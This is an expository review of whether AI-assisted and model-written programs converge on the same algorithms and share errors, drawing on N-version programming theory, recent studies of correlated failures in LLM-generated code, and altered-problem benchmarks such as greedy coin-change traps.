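AI assistance doesn't necessarily make people's algorithms more alike. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 Python submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning site, from 2019 to mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, submissions to the same contest became more alike in wording, but the similarity of their approaches, measured with code embeddings, did not change significantly. He attributes this to people telling the assistant which method to use and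 leaving the details to it. However, the embeddings may have missed finer changes, and submissions to contests with more AI-written comments were slightly more similar in approach.

In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026), 20 programmers solved some tasks with GitHub Copilot and others without it. On algorithmic tasks, the solutions written with Copilot were significantly more alike than those written without it, although the number of unique ideas was about the same. Programmers who came up with ideas themselves and used Copilot only to write or check code produced more varied solutions than those who relied on it for ideas.

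## Whether models that share a route also share errors

When two models solve a problem with the same algorithm, their agreement may come from similar training examples rather than the method's merits, since models tend to choose approaches that are popular among people. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, ten models wrote Prim's algorithm, which correctly finds the cheapest set of links connecting a graph. Four of the programs were fast and six were slow, and each group's running time grew much like that of an existing implementation. Writing the slower version looks more like repeating familiar code than searching for the best method.

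To interpret agreement between two models, a researcher also has to know whether the programs are right:

| | Both programs right | Both programs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Same route** | The method works here, but the models may have chosen it out of habit | The method may be at fault |
| **Different routes** | Two methods support the same answer | The cause is probably not the algorithm |

If two greedy programs both return seven coins for 68, the second result adds little confidence, because a flaw in the greedy rule would affect both. Agreement between a greedy program and one that uses a table is better evidence, because the table method doesn't depend on the promise about the coins.

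If two greedy programs both return 3 coins instead of 2 for an amount of 6 with coins worth 1, 3 and 4, they have a *shared blind spot*, an error that several models make because they use the same unsuitable approach. If both crash when the amount is 0, the bug they share is unrelated to the greedy approach. If a greedy program and a table-based program both crash on 0, the likely causes are an easily overlooked input or an unclear problem statement.

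When models take the same route but only one program is wrong, the cause is probably a coding mistake. If the routes differ, one of the methods may be unsuitable for the problem.

### N-version programming and hard inputs

Engineers have studied shared errors in N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in the late 1970s. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and a system runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about 0.03% of inputs. If they all fail on the same inputs, the majority is still wrong 1% of the time.

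*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, a hypothesis Knight and Leveson rejected at the 99% confidence level. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A later experiment by Cai and colleagues, with better-trained programmers and a more stable specification, found far fewer coincident failures.

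Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate teams might fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var is the variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose no program ever fails on 90% of inputs, and each program has a 40% chance of failing on each of the others. A program then fails on 4% of inputs on average, so independence predicts that two programs fail together on 0.16%. The true figure is 10% × 0.4² = 1.6%, ten times as high, even though neither team influenced the other.

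Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs from two different development processes, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both processes, and negative if different inputs are hard for each. Routes can affect which inputs are hard. Two greedy coin programs fail on the same coins, but a greedy program and a table-based one may rarely fail together, because the greedy program fails on unsuitable coins and the table-based one runs out of memory on huge amounts.

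### How often model-written programs fail together

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt style. They discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each problem, they ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest allowed inputs.

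For each pair of programs, the excess is the number of tests both failed minus the number expected by chance, measured in standard deviations. Two programs that each fail four of ten tests would share 1.6 failures on average by chance. If they fail the same four, the excess is three standard deviations. The average excess was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. This increase is partly arithmetic, because the excess for two programs with identical failures grows with the number of tests T. It equals √(T − 1), which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.5 for 21.

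Majority voting helped only modestly. Single programs were fully correct 88% of the time, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%. Using different languages helped less than using different models, and using different prompts hardly helped. No combination of models beat the strongest one, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time.

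The comparison with independence assumes that all tests for a problem are equally hard. Some of the missing gain could therefore arise because some tests are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, even if the models share no method.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared models with people on three old contest problems. They collected programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal from 14 models, along with thousands of human programs written before language models were in common use. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same input, and measured the improvement from pairing as the average failure rate of single programs divided by that of pairs. If failures were independent, pairing programs with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would give a 10,000-fold improvement.

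| Problem | Failure rate of single programs | Independent failures | Two human programs | Two model programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 |

Pairing a human program with a model's program often worked better than pairing two human programs or two model programs. The improvement was 6,342-fold on 3n+1 and 407-fold on Factovisors.

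However, a large improvement doesn't prove that the programs have different faults. Almeida and colleagues reached these low failure rates by discarding the least reliable programs, which left mostly perfect ones. Suppose 99% of programs are perfect and the rest all have the same fault, which makes them fail on the same 1% of inputs. A single program then fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs on average. Both programs are faulty in only 1 in 10,000 pairs, so pairs fail on one in a million inputs on average. That is a 100-fold improvement, even though all the faulty programs have the same fault.

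Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, systems in which a model can run its code and correct it. They tested 23 models across five agent systems, each in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Some programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though different agents had written them in different languages.

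Taking the majority of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Most of these (10,296) included at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that never failed on their own, and two such programs outvote a faulty third. The other 1,548 contained at least two faulty programs whose failures never coincided.

### What caused the shared failures

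None of the three studies labels the programs by algorithm, so none shows whether programs that use the same algorithm fail together more often than programs that use different ones. Nogueira and colleagues measured how similar the code was, which is a poor guide to the algorithm. Almeida and colleagues suggest that models share "deep algorithmic biases" from overlapping training data, but they measured only which tests each program failed.

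The strongest evidence about methods comes from reading the faulty programs. In Ron and colleagues' study, the most common fault was in a test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) covers all three points. If the limit is 2.2, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit. Programs in all three languages and from several agents made this mistake. It is a shared blind spot in the sense used here, although the paper doesn't count how many programs used each method.

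Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs for fifteen problems. On one problem, many programs repeated a step K times instead of calculating the answer directly, and they ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

Other shared failures had little to do with the choice of algorithm. The 3n+1 problem gives two numbers, i and j, and asks for the longest sequence that starts from any number between them. Almeida and colleagues tested every pair with i from 1 to 100 and j from 1 to 50. On 3,725 of these 5,000 inputs, human programs failed about 43% of the time and programs from commercial models about 2.5%. Exactly 3,725 of the pairs have i larger than j, so many people probably assumed that the smaller number came first, a mistake that is possible with any method of computing the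 sequences. On Factors and Factorials, the models failed on nearly all inputs, which Almeida and colleagues attribute to requirements such as the exact output format.

Ambiguous specifications can also cause shared failures. In the missile problem, programs could measure an angle in two ways that are mathematically equivalent but sometimes give different results under the specification's rounding rule. The programs that disagreed with the reference solution may have read the specification differently.

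Programs can also make the same underlying mistake but fail on different inputs. For one problem about connections on a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most of them relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Comparing only the failed tests would have overestimated how much their mistakes differed.

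### Changing a condition that the usual route needs

A more direct test is to change a condition that makes the usual route valid and ask the models to solve the new problem. For the coin problem, the two prompts are identical except that the coins are worth 1, 5, 10 and 25 in one and 1, 3 and 4 in the other. Unlike a probe input, which tests an existing program, this test lets the model choose another algorithm.

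A model that uses a greedy algorithm for the original coins and a table for the new ones has adapted. One that uses a greedy algorithm for both has reused a method that no longer works. A model that fills a table both times gives no evidence of whether it can adapt, because a table is valid for both sets of coins.

The tests have to include amounts on which the greedy algorithm fails. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, these are 6, 10, 14 and every fourth amount after that. A greedy program would pass if it were tested only on 5, 8 and 12.

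Van Melkebeek derives greedy algorithms from dynamic programs, and each derivation depends on a specific restriction, which helps identify the condition to change. The table also includes a control for each problem, a similar change that leaves the usual route valid.

| Problem | Usual route | Change that makes it invalid | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins 1, 5, 10, 25 | Largest coin first | Coins 1, 3, 4 | Coins 1, 5, 10, 50 |
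| Meetings of equal value | Earliest finish first | Different values | Every value is 3 instead of 1 |
| Knapsack with items of equal value | Lightest item first | Different values | Every value is 3 instead of 1 |
| Shortest path, no negative lengths | Dijkstra, each point once | Some one-way links have negative lengths, but no loop has a negative total | All lengths doubled |

The control matters because any change to a familiar problem may cause errors. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, success rates fell by more than 10 percentage points when graphs came as a grid instead of a list of links, although the same algorithm still worked. Models can also generate controls automatically. *UniCode* (2025) prompts a model to change a problem's rules but keep the basic algorithm, for example by having someone climb stairs two or three at a time instead of one or two.

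One pair of coin sets may be unusual, so testing several is worthwhile. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022), an early paper on this kind of test, proposed leaving gaps in a problem statement, filling them with different values, and comparing the success rates. For the coin problem, a researcher could compare ten sets on which the greedy algorithm works with ten on which it doesn't.

### Experiments with altered programming problems

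Song and colleagues' benchmark of 598 altered contest problems is the closest to this test. One source problem is the meeting problem with equal values, which the greedy earliest-finish rule solves. The altered version gives each meeting a type and limits how often the type may change between consecutive chosen meetings. The greedy rule no longer works, so the new solution uses dynamic programming.

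On a set of 52 problems, GPT-5.4 solved 92.3% of the originals and 55.8% of the altered versions on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 86.5% to 56.5%. Reuse of the old algorithm explains only part of this drop, since it occurred in 8.5% of all programs by GPT-5.4 and 5.6% of those by Claude. Many altered problems also need a harder algorithm, and the benchmark has no control versions of similar difficulty that the old algorithm still solves.

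Song and colleagues classified 400 of GPT-4o's wrong programs by hand. Of these, 42.3% failed because they used the old algorithm, 21.8% because their methods were too slow, and only 9.0% because of coding bugs. Familiarity also seems to have helped GPT-4o with the original problems. It solved 82.4% of those published in 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024. Its success rate on the altered versions fell only from 44.2% to 40.7%, so harder problems in later years are unlikely to explain the whole decline on the originals.

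Some models may share a weakness on greedy traps, which are problems altered so that a greedy rule fails. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored 33.3% on the three traps tested. One of these is the knapsack problem described earlier, whose tests accepted a wrong greedy method in every sampled run. The three models therefore seem to have failed the other two problems, which Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B solved. The paper doesn't report which algorithms the failed programs used.

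The figures for the older models are tentative because they come partly from a set of only 11 problems and conflict with each other. GPT-4o's success rate falls from 76.9% to 50.0% in one comparison but stays at 72.7% in another.

In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled for difficulty more carefully. They changed one element of the logic in the reference solutions to 1,518 Python tasks, then had a model write a new description to match. Four programmers judged that 91% of the new tasks in the simpler collection and 79% in the harder one were about as difficult as the originals. The rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier.

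The researchers calculated an index of harmful reuse by multiplying the similarity between the model's new program and the original solution by the relative fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the relative fall is 0.25, and with a similarity of 0.6 the index is 0.15. A model that reuses old code without losing accuracy therefore scores zero.

On the simpler tasks, the index for Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.072 at half a billion parameters to zero at 32 billion. The larger models' programs were often at least as similar to the original solutions as the smaller models' programs were, but they included the necessary change. On the harder tasks, the index remained substantial even for the largest model. This suggests that using a familiar solution is not itself a weakness, provided the model changes the parts that no longer apply. However, the measure compares code rather than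 algorithms, and many of the changes were too small to require a different route.

Experiments on puzzles have found larger effects. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), scores often fell by more than half when the researchers subtly changed the conditions of 158 familiar problems. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that all eleven models tested sometimes reused remembered reasoning on altered logic puzzles. *Recitation over Reasoning* also considers whether models mistake a changed condition for a typo. Models could make the same mistake with unusual coin values, so the prompt should state that the values are intentional.

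*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) describes a direct search for shared weaknesses. A language model reads several other models' reasoning and programs for one problem and looks for a single feature that all the successful attempts rely on. It then proposes one edit to the problem that should make them all fail. This method can uncover a shared weakness that nobody had thought to test, but it can't show how common such weaknesses are, because it keeps searching for edits that cause failures.

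### Separating the route from the difficulty of the input

If several models fail on an altered problem, the problem may simply be hard. Difficulty may also explain why models fail on the same inputs, since such failures occur in Eckhardt and Lee's model without any shared method.

Route labels make it possible to check this. For one input, let a be the share of greedy programs that fail and b the share of table programs. If programs fail independently once their route and the input are fixed, two greedy programs both fail with probability a², two tables with probability b², and one of each with probability ab. The average for the two kinds of same-route pair exceeds the figure for mixed pairs by

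(a² + b²)/2 − ab = (a − b)²/2

If an input is equally hard for both routes, same-route and mixed pairs fail together equally often. If 80% of greedy programs and 20% of table programs fail, same-route pairs fail together 34% of the time on average and mixed pairs 16%. The researcher calculates the difference for each input separately and then averages, so differences in difficulty between inputs cannot create a gap. Each pair should contain programs from two different models, because programs from one model may share other habits.

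The gap could still reflect the strength of the models. If weak models tend to use greedy algorithms and strong ones tend to use tables, greedy programs will fail more often even if the method is equally good. The researcher can control for this by asking every model to use each route by name, so that weak and strong models contribute equally to each family. If failure rates still differ by route, the models' general ability doesn't explain the difference.

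Asking for a method by name also helps with altered problems. If a model writes a greedy program for coins worth 1, 3 and 4 but writes a correct table-based program when asked for one, it was able to solve the problem and chose the wrong method. The control version, with coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 50, shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from changing the problem at all. Suppose a model solves the original problem in 95% of attempts, the control in 90%, and the version with coins worth 1, 3 and 4 in 60%. The control accounts for 5 points of the 35-point drop. If most of the additional wrong programs are greedy, the other 30 points are probably due to the greedy method no longer always working with the new coins.

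The specific wrong answers can also indicate whether two programs share a method. Making 30 from coins worth 1, 10 and 25 takes at least 3 coins, but a greedy program returns 6. If two programs both return 6, that is much stronger evidence of a shared method than knowing only that both are wrong. Nogueira and colleagues compared only passes and failures, as did Almeida and colleagues, so their results could not show when programs gave the same wrong answer.
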